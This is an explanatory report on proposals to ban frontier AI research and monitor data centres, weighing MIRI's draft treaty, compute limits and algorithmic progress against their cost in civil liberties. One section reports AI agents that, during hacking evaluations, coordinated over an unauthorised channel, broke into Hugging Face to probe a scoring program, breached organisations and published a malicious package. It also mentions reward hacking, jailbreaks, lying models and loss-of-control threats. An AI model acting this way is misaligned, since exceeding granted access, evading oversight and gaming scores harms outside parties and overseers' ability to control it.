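# Banning frontier AI research and monitoring data centres: the case for it and its cost in civil liberties

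## What a ban on frontier AI research would cover, and who has asked for one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A ban on frontier AI research would make some or all of the work of building them unlawful. Most proposals would limit the computation a developer may use to create a model and have inspectors check the data centres where that computation takes place. The strictest would also prohibit research into certain methods, whether or not anyone builds a model with them. Neither the United States nor China, the two countries whose developers lead the field, had adopted a ban by early December 2026.

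Supporters of a ban say that AI much more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. They want governments to stop both the research and the large-scale training until scientists know how to make such AI safe. Civil-liberties critics reply that a state could enforce such a ban only by censoring science, searching private computers and gathering powers that threaten people more than the technology does. A third camp would let development continue under narrower rules, such as compulsory testing, outside audits and emergency powers to halt a particular model.

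### Training, compute and superintelligence

Current AI models consist largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To train a model, a developer runs a vast quantity of text, images or practice tasks through it and adjusts the weights a little at each step to improve the outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task, and it does not change the weights. A ban on training would therefore still allow existing models to run. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference, since the same chips in the same building can do both.

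Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes. Developers measure a training run's compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The usual point of reference is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and about 30 models had passed that line by 2025, according to the *Summary* of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. A single act of inference takes far less compute. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations to produce one word or piece of a word. An answer of a thousand such pieces takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses as much compute as fifty billion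 answers.

AI chips are processors that perform very many of these operations at once. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. MIRI bases its proposal on this narrow supply chain because governments can monitor hardware much more easily than software.

The proposals compare different kinds of chips using H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, which is three to ten times that of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and formed a cluster about as large as a well-funded university laboratory would have. An H100 performs at most on the order of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip more than 300 years, sixteen chips about 20 years, and 10,000 chips about 12 days. Real runs take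 longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. As an illustration, if better methods halved the compute needed every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would take a tenth of that in a little over three years, and a group with a tenth of the chips could build it. A fixed ceiling on training compute would then allow models it once excluded, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well.

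Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has no unit of measurement. The term usually means AI that greatly exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but those who would ban it draw the line in different places. Hardin (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the best-known public appeals, defines it in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced a bill against superintelligence in September 2026, also include any AI capable enough "to destroy or disempower humanity", Common Dreams reported. A system could meet that test and still be worse than people at most things.

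President Donald Trump added to the confusion that same month by telling his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". When American officials now speak of "SI", they mean AI in general.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

People use the words "pause" and "ban" for four different measures, and a person can favour any one of them while opposing the rest.

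A pause on large training runs stops a measurable activity for a limited time. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Sanders and Casar would pause the training of systems that require at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Developers of smaller models could continue their work, and the public could presumably keep using models already on the market.

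A permanent ban on superintelligence would apply to a kind of system that nobody has yet built. On its own, it would leave companies free to train ever larger models until somebody judged that the next one would be superintelligent. Sanders and Casar combine the ban with their pause, which would prevent this for as long as the pause lasts.

Restrictions on research would cover work that may need little computing. MIRI would have governments monitor or prohibit research into more efficient AI chips, training spread over many sites, and methods that sharply cut the compute a general-purpose model requires. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. A mathematician could break such a rule by publishing a better training method, without starting a training run. The dispute over free speech and academic freedom therefore centres far more on research restrictions than on limits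 on compute.

A moratorium on building data centres stops construction, usually in one town or county, and has little to do with what the chips inside would compute. American voters decided roughly 45 local measures on data centres in November 2026. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, puts the number of restrictive measures that passed at about 33, while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) puts it at over 40. On either count, the votes are weak evidence of what voters think about AI research, since Landes traces them mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Refusing a new data centre does not limit training in existing ones, and a national ceiling on training would still allow new data centres for inference. The same politicians often champion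 both construction moratoriums and research bans, which helps explain why the two are confused. Sanders, for example, called for a halt to data-centre construction before he proposed to ban superintelligence, as Tom's Hardware recalled in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The first widely publicised demand came in March, within weeks of GPT-4's release. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors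 would check.

The signatories hoped that researchers would turn to making existing systems more accurate, more interpretable and safer, and said expressly that they did not want to halt AI development in general. They also asked for official tracking of "large pools of computational capability", an early form of the chip monitoring set out in detail in later proposals. They cited human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) as fields where society had already held back. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported the letter in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The total later passed 31,000, but the laboratories continued training.

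Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who had warned about AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign. In a TIME article published the same day, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but thought the signatories were "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He wanted the halt to be indefinite and worldwide. To enforce it, he argued, allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange in order to reduce the risk of large training runs.

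On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter text. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports the work. The statement gives no time limit or figure for compute, and does not mention enforcement.

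The signatories are unusually varied. Hardin names the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Prince Harry and Meghan. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the institute's website later showed 134,015 signatures.

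The signatories did not all agree on what they were signing. Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone proceeds. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The wording allows both readings because the prohibition ends when two conditions hold, which makes it a safety requirement if scientists can meet them soon and an indefinite ban if they cannot.

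In a poll of Americans that the institute published alongside the statement, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His claim goes further than the published figures, because it appears to count everyone who did not support unregulated development as an opponent of the race.

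Detailed texts followed in November 2025, when MIRI published its draft treaty between the United States and China, and on 23 and 24 September 2026, when Sanders and Casar introduced their companion bills. When Sanders announced the plan three weeks before the bills, he became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

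### Where governments stand in December 2026

The American government opposes restraints on AI development. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams inferred from his remarks that he did not know the word's technical meaning, so he was probably defending AI development in general rather than superintelligence. Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models.

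The administration relies on a voluntary accord instead of binding rules. Trump signed it at the end of September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and said they would aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these measures caps training. Three days before the meeting, Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own proposals for slowing development, described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Trump still maintained that nobody should slow it down, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

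Chinese leaders speak more cautiously, though they have asked for coordination, not a ban. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called on the two countries to guard jointly against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Trump, who was in Shenzhen for the same Asia-Pacific summit, said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

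The two governments now talk about the subject. At their September summit in Washington they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would let the two sides exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and give them a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (Head Topics, 2026, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*). After the Shenzhen talks he announced a further understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks.

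On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. In MIRI's account of how a treaty might come about, channels between officials come early, followed by advance notice of major training runs and later by verifiable limits on training. The US and China have such a channel, but they have not announced any agreement on advance notice or limits.

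In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A day later Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, urged her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda, and Sanders repeated the demand on the Senate floor on 2 December. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, the poll cannot show how many of those voters want a ban.

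Both bills remain in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators when every member votes, and the Democrats fall well short of both. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him, a federal ban is very unlikely before his term ends in January 2029.

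## The case for stopping research as well as training

Supporters of a research ban argue in two steps. They hold that superintelligence is too dangerous to build with present methods, and then that governments could not prevent it for long by limiting training runs alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, make both arguments. Their case for a halt comes down to four premises:

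1. Nobody has a reliable method of making a superintelligent system safe, and developers are not on course to find one before they build such a system.
2. Competition prevents any single company or country from stopping on its own.
3. Nobody could reverse a failure, because a system able to disempower humanity could also prevent people from correcting it.
4. Even a 10% chance of human extinction far exceeds the risk that governments tolerate in any other field.

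Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should jointly prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until the danger has passed. This conclusion depends partly on timing, since a halt now would achieve little if superintelligence were a century away. They think a few more years of progress like the last five could take AI well beyond human level in nearly every domain.

### Why supporters expect safety methods to fail

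The safety argument starts with training. An automated process sets a model's weights, so developers do not write its behaviour line by line and cannot set its goals by hand afterwards. Researchers can sometimes find and strengthen a pattern in the weights associated with a particular subject, but they cannot say with confidence why a model made a given choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training. Alignment, which means making an AI system's aims agree with what people intend, therefore depends on training and testing whose results nobody can fully check.

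Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still "jailbreak" leading models by wording requests so that the models produce something their developers tried to rule out. Models also "reward hack", getting a high score by exploiting a fault in a test instead of doing the task. Some lie to their users. These failures show that present training does not reliably produce the intended conduct, but they fall well short of showing that a superintelligent system would turn on humanity. That conclusion also depends on such a system pursuing goals of its own, and on those goals conflicting with human survival. Scher and colleagues offer general reasons for believing this but say that they do not fully defend the claim in the treaty text.

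Events in 2026 gave supporters better evidence that developers can lose control of their own tests. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were the likely source, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026.

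METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and OpenAI released their own reports the same day.

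Anthropic had disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that the company had misconfigured, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model, Mythos 5, was responsible for a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package ran on 15 systems.

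Both companies were testing their models' ability to hack, so neither case shows an AI system attacking unprompted. Anthropic's breaches also began with a configuration error, which a more careful company could avoid. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to what supporters of a ban fear, because hundreds of agents cooperated through an unapproved channel in pursuit of a score, and the developer took a week to trace the damage to them.

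Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They add that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because it would go on without him. A company can stop briefly on its own initiative, as OpenAI did when it suspended some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But a two-week pause gives up little of a lead that lasts months, and MIRI wants a halt that could last decades.

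Loss of control is claimed to differ from the other dangers of AI because nobody could undo it. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted cyberattacks and even engineered pathogens. But a system that escaped human control might cause extinction, either deliberately, to stop people from building a rival, or as a by-product of pursuing some unrelated aim. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents, which they couldn't do if the first serious accident killed everyone.

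Nobody can say in advance how capable a system must be to pose this danger. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares further development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake early. Stopping early also makes enforcement easier, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors must police every use of it as well as any new training.

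### The dispute over a 10% risk

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the main one they cite, supports a weaker claim. Of the researchers who responded, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. The median answer was therefore below 10%, and it covered other extremely bad outcomes as well as extinction.

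The individual estimates in the treaty text have the same weakness, in that they aren't limited to extinction. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%.

MIRI's own leaders think 10% is far too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues use 10% because people who reject the book's conclusion may still accept that figure, and they argue that a 10% risk would be enough to justify a halt. They compare it with risks in the nuclear industry, among other fields, where society insists on strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and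 would kill millions of times fewer people. With a world population of about eight billion, that means roughly a one-in-several-thousand chance of an accident that kills several thousand people.

One objection to the comparison with nuclear power is that engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from past failures of pumps and valves, whereas superintelligence has no such record and no accepted theory for calculating the odds. Estimates therefore rest on opinion, and skill at building AI models does not make a person good at forecasting their effect on civilisation. Someone who answers 10% may mean little more than "unlikely, but I cannot rule it out". A sceptic can fairly say that governments should not restrict science for decades on the basis of that number when 0.1% or 50% would be equally defensible.

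Supporters reply that a risk can be large even if nobody knows its size. A government that lets development continue is also making a bet about the risk, even if it never states the odds. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should set conservative limits because nobody can predict when a system will become dangerous. The exact probability also matters less than the dispute over it suggests, because even a 1% chance of extinction would amount to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

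This argument answers anyone who treats an unmeasured risk as zero. It isn't enough to justify a halt, because people can imagine disasters from many technologies and can rule out few of them with certainty. Singling out AI requires evidence, such as the opacity of training, the failures of control in 2026 and the lack of any tested remedy. A halt would also leave some risk in place, since somebody might cheat, and it would have drawbacks of its own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge several, including the loss of useful AI, leaks of sensitive information through inspections and some new opportunities for authoritarian government. A government needs to know how much risk a halt would remove and how much harm it would do, and a survey of AI researchers can measure neither.

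### How better methods would erode a training limit

Suppose governments accept this argument and forbid training runs above a fixed amount of compute, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI proposes. How long the limit would hold depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by a factor r each year, then a model that at first needs C₀ will after t years need only

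C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

Scher and colleagues take r to be about 3. Their figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. They also tested whether the pace had changed around each year from 2016 to 2020 and found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they had too little data to exclude a smaller one. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and developers have since come to rely heavily on later stages.

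Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a rate of about 6. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. To measure how much extra compute improves ability when the method stays the same, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each built to one recipe in several sizes. They attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods. The three generations implied rates of 4, 5 and 20, and allowing for statistical error widened the range to between 1, which means no progress, and 50. Each generation included only four models, so the central estimate of 6 is based on very little data.

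A third estimate is far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track how the smallest training run that had reached each level of ability shrank over time. The compute needed fell by a median of 16× per year across the levels, and by about 60× per year in a weighted average. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba fit this pattern. Qwen3-30B-A3B came seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute.

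Readers who commented on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* doubted the method because the rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2× to almost 30,000× per year. They also suspected that developers had tuned newer models to the tests. One of the sharpest critics still agreed that 3× per year was too low. MIRI's analyst personally forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2× and 200×.

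These numbers partly measure different things. Catch-up progress is the rate at which others can reproduce an existing ability with less compute. It is fast partly because of distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. Under a ban, rapid catch-up would let small groups match the best models that existed when the ban began, but not go much further, because they would have no stronger model to learn from. The lower estimates are therefore probably a better guide to MIRI's main worry, that somebody will go beyond the frontier.

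Other informed guesses fall in between. In 2025, Amodei suggested about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 and a likely range of 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

MIRI would let people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 40% of that capacity, sixteen perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years of progress at r = 3, training a model of the same ability takes a twenty-seventh of the compute, so the sixteen chips finish in about ten weeks. At r = 6, they finish in under nine days.

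| Estimate | What it measures | r | Time for sixteen H100s after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | – | 1 | about 5 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 67 days |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, by test scores | 6 | 8.4 days |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 1.8 days |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 11 hours |

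The calculation assumes that the chips run without interruption, that r stays constant and applies equally to small and large clusters, and that the owners learn of every improvement. These assumptions are much less plausible in the last rows of the table, so the twelve minutes that the formula gives for MIRI's upper figure of 60 should not be treated as a forecast.

The fixed ability in the example is also well short of superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit. Sixteen H100s would need almost 5,000 years to train a model that requires 10²⁷ FLOP at the outset. If research cut the compute required by a factor of three each year (r = 3), the same chips could train that model in one year after about eight years of progress. At r = 6, they could do so after about five. At these rates, a training limit with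 no control on research might provide a delay of several years, whereas MIRI wants decades.

A government could respond by lowering the limits every year. At r = 3, a limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to five after one year and to less than one after three, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and say it would be morally undesirable anyway. They argue for restricting research partly because governments would otherwise have to choose between abandoning the limit and monitoring everybody's computers.

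### Breakthroughs, inspections and automated research

Progress sometimes comes in jumps. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that it alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals almost two years of progress at r = 3. Steady improvement would give governments time to see a limit weakening, but a jump might come with little warning. In the example, one more jump of that size would cut the ten weeks to nine days.

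A different approach to AI might need much less compute from the start. Scher and colleagues mention designs modelled on the brain, fast genetic algorithms and the older method of programming explicit rules. They observe that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist, though not that anyone is close to finding them. A government would also find this kind of research the hardest to stop, because a few people with ordinary computers could pursue it and nobody knows which line of work to watch.

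Some discoveries would weaken the inspections. With present methods, the chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates, while chips doing inference exchange much less data. Inspectors could therefore allow inference and prevent training by connecting groups of chips only through slow cables. If researchers learned to train well over slow connections, that safeguard would fail, and a developer could divide one run among many small sites. More efficient chips would also make a hidden data centre harder to detect, because it would draw less electricity.

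The prospect of AI systems that do AI research makes a ban on that research more urgent. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Governments can interview those people, offer them other work and threaten them with prison. But anyone who holds the weights of an AI system with the same skills can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and threats would not deter the copies. When Scher wrote, in June 2026, companies were working to automate their researchers' jobs but still depended heavily on people. He expected that to change substantially within several years.

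Automation might also increase r, because better methods would produce better automated researchers, which would then find still better methods. Epoch AI explains that in the usual model this loop accelerates only if the returns to research effort exceed a threshold, and published estimates fall on both sides of it. A shortage of compute for experiments could slow the loop even if returns are high. Supporters of an early ban can fairly say that automation would make enforcement much harder whether or not the loop accelerates.

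### Whether methods would keep improving under a limit

The worked example assumes that methods would go on improving at their historical rate after governments froze compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt this. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from an older type of network called the LSTM to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes they could not test still left the total gain below 100-fold.

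Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers made the models larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage for the transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, switching from the LSTM to the transformer and improving this balance account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

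If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like steady invention came from applying more compute to a few good ideas. A training limit would then also slow the improvement of methods, and they list regulation among the possible causes of such a slowdown. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise a breakthrough, since an idea that works well at large scale may look poor in a small experiment. A 100-fold gain over eleven years, the most that Gundlach and colleagues allow at small scale, means an r of about 1.5. After three years of progress at that rate, sixteen H100s would still need about a year and a half, instead of ten weeks.

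That figure probably overstates how effective the limit would be. Even the ten-week run in the example uses 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, nearly three times the scale at which the transformer's advantage reached 352-fold. A small group would therefore already benefit from the major past discoveries. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would also allow experiments about 75 times larger than a typical notable model of 2023.

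The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a current model. The experiments did not test better data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI objected that an earlier version, which extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, extended the results across five orders of magnitude. It also noted that abilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale.

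The urgency of a research ban depends on r, which nobody has measured in a world where compute isn't growing. Almost any plausible value above 1 would eventually make a fixed limit ineffective, so MIRI is probably right that a limit on training could not last for decades by itself. The evidence is too weak to show that it would fail within three years. Scher uses the same findings to argue that a research ban would be easier to enforce, because hidden researchers who had to test their ideas at scale would need more chips, making them easier to detect.

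### What would happen to safety research

MIRI intends the halt to give researchers time to solve alignment, so a ban that ended alignment research would defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only once the field had a record of success over several years. Their draft restricts only work that would materially advance artificial superintelligence or undermine inspections, so researchers could presumably still study what happens inside existing models and try to detect deception in them.

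Much other safety work would be harder to classify, since a method that makes a model do what people want often also makes it more useful. Gundlach and colleagues count constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, among the methods that enable new capabilities, but Anthropic developed it largely to make its models harmless. An official deciding whether such work brought superintelligence closer could reasonably answer either way.

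Researchers would also have no stronger models to test. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems. A method might therefore work on every model available during the halt and fail on a stronger one built afterwards, so the years of success that MIRI asks for would be less reassuring than they seem.

Some developers hope to escape this difficulty by having AI do the safety research. OpenAI's former Superalignment team had that aim, and it remains a focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. If it worked, a short pause might be enough. A strict ban could prevent this, because a model that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too. Scher considers rules to stop anyone from developing such models, such as capping code at 5% of training data.

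Scher and colleagues accept the loss because they do not trust the plan to use AI systems to solve alignment. Early systems may be too weak to solve it quickly, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a much longer one because nobody can know beforehand how long solving alignment will take.

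## What the written proposals would forbid

MIRI and its leaders have twice written their proposed ban in treaty language. The fuller version is the agreement by Scher and colleagues. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters call their numbers guesses and say they are not well versed in international law. In the US Congress, Sanders has introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres and, later, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar sponsors in the House.

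### Training runs and chips under the MIRI treaty

Both MIRI texts would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Some models already in public use exceed the ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 took four times the permitted compute, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about five times. People could go on using such models, but nobody could lawfully train another with that much compute.

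Scher and colleagues keep the ceiling low partly because they expect methods to improve before any agreement takes effect. By then, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be more capable than one trained with the same compute today.

The book's treaty has a second, lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of a model after its first long stage. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. Otherwise a developer could take the strongest model available and use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to improve it.

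A government would report each run in the monitored range to a new International Superintelligence Agency before the run began. The report would include all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and the agency's staff could examine the data under supervision. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period repeatedly, subject to appeal. It could also demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

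These rules would affect some universities as well as companies. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of capacity reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so a well-funded academic laboratory could need an international agency's approval for an experiment of that length.

Sixteen H100-equivalents is also the largest cluster that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility. The book's treaty defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips form a single cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines exchange more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would therefore exceed the limit if they were in the same building. So would every supercomputer, presumably including those used for weather forecasting.

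Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them to declared sites, where inspectors could check how they were used. Owners of smaller collections could keep them as long as they did not link them together or move them to avoid monitoring. The limit of sixteen is twice the number that Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in their book. The drafters believe it is probably still safe "for some time yet" and expect the agency to revise it.

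The treaty would let the agency's Executive Council authorise larger runs, by a two-thirds vote, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agency's head considers safe. Without that vote, a medical model that needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

The limits on compute matter more in practice than the definition of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while the book's treaty defines it as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for the second ability by letting a system attempt it. The treaty avoids this problem with a legal presumption that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to create ASI. The presumption would apply even to a company that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a translation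 program.

### Where restricted research would begin

Article VIII of the proposal by Scher and colleagues would ban some research outright and have authorities supervise other research, which it classes as controlled. It also covers teaching, publishing and funding, so a person could violate it without running an experiment.

The article's reach depends largely on what counts as a method of building frontier AI. The book's treaty gives a very broad definition, which covers:

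- the design of a model;
- optimisers, the rules that determine how training adjusts the weights;
- tokenisers, which divide text into pieces that a model can process;
- the selection and generation of training data;
- ways of dividing a training run among many chips;
- training algorithms, including those for reinforcement learning and other post-training.

Much of ordinary machine-learning research concerns something on this list. A student who tests a new optimiser on a tiny model is studying one of these methods, and so is a linguist who removes duplicate pages from a collection of texts. MIRI wants to restrict only research that materially advances superintelligence or endangers verification, so officials would have to judge each project by its likely effect.

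Officials often cannot tell in advance which research is a step towards superintelligence. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, and an official reading their proposal would have had little reason to restrict it. The problem is worse because some methods show their full value only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Officials would therefore miss some breakthroughs unless they also restricted a great deal of harmless work.

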